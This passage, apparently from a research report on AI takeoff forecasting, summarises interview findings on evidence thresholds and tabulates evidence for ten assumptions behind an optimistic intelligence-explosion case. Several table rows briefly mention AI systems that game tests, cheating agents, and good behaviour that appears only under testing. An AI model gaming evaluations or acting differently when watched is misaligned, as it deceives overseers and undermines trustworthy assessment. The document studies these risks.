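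The most useful interview answers were about evidence. Coding milestones, such as 10,000 lines of correct code or a 40-hour time horizon, came up in eight interviews. Demonstrations, such as success in mathematics contests, new algorithms or a model trained without human help, came up in five. AI has since gone well beyond contest mathematics, so repeating the interviews would show whether people who named that kind of milestone have changed their minds.

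One interviewee warned that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. The same problem affects tests of takeoff. Anyone can check a threshold of 10,000 lines of code, but it may have little to do with whether research is accelerating. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. If they do, outsiders might not see the decisive evidence without reporting rules.

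### Evidence for each assumption

The table covers the ten assumptions of the optimistic case one by one. Assumptions four to seven also matter for an intelligence explosion, whether or not its outcome is good.

| Assumption | What optimists expect to see | What sceptics expect to see | Existing data | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change has long been accelerating | Acceleration under any fair rule for counting events | A pattern that depends on which events people count | Rough estimates of population and output; hand-picked milestones | A list of milestones from a rule fixed in advance |
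| Biology, culture and technology evolve alike | One model predicts progress in all three | Each needs its own explanation | Patents, fossils and computer simulations | The same measure of improvement applied to all three |
| Copying and selection preserve improvements | Good ideas outlast errors | Errors and cheating spread too | Group experiments; tests of AI teams | Long experiments on work that is hard to check |
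| Each generation speeds up the next | Growing gains in repeated swap tests; r above 1 | Shrinking gains; r below 1 | Estimates of r on both sides of 1; a few swap tests | Swap tests over several generations; companies' efficiency data |
| New methods replace exhausted ones in time | Progress continues after a method reaches its limit | Long plateaus between breakthroughs | Histories of chips and AI model designs | Records of failed searches as well as successful ones |
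| Resources do not run short | Small experiments find methods that work at scale | Progress follows the supply of chips and experiments | Companies' purchases; scaling tests on small models | Randomised computing budgets; tests on very large models |
| Machines can do inventive work | AI makes discoveries that change how companies train models | AI carries out plans well but chooses poor ones | Mathematical proofs; two failed research tests | Repeats with newer models and human teams on equal budgets |
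| The world changes almost as fast as AI | Productivity rises soon after AI improves | Effects take decades | Business surveys and national statistics | Records linking AI use on particular tasks to firms' output |
| Winning ideas and tools benefit people | Widely used systems leave their users better off | Systems spread because they capture attention or game tests | Studies of cheating agents; economic scenarios | Long-term measures of benefit, separate from use and sales |
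| AI keeps good aims as it improves | Good behaviour persists in each successor | Aims drift, or good behaviour appears only in tests | Training experiments on current and older models | Tests across generations that models cannot recognise |
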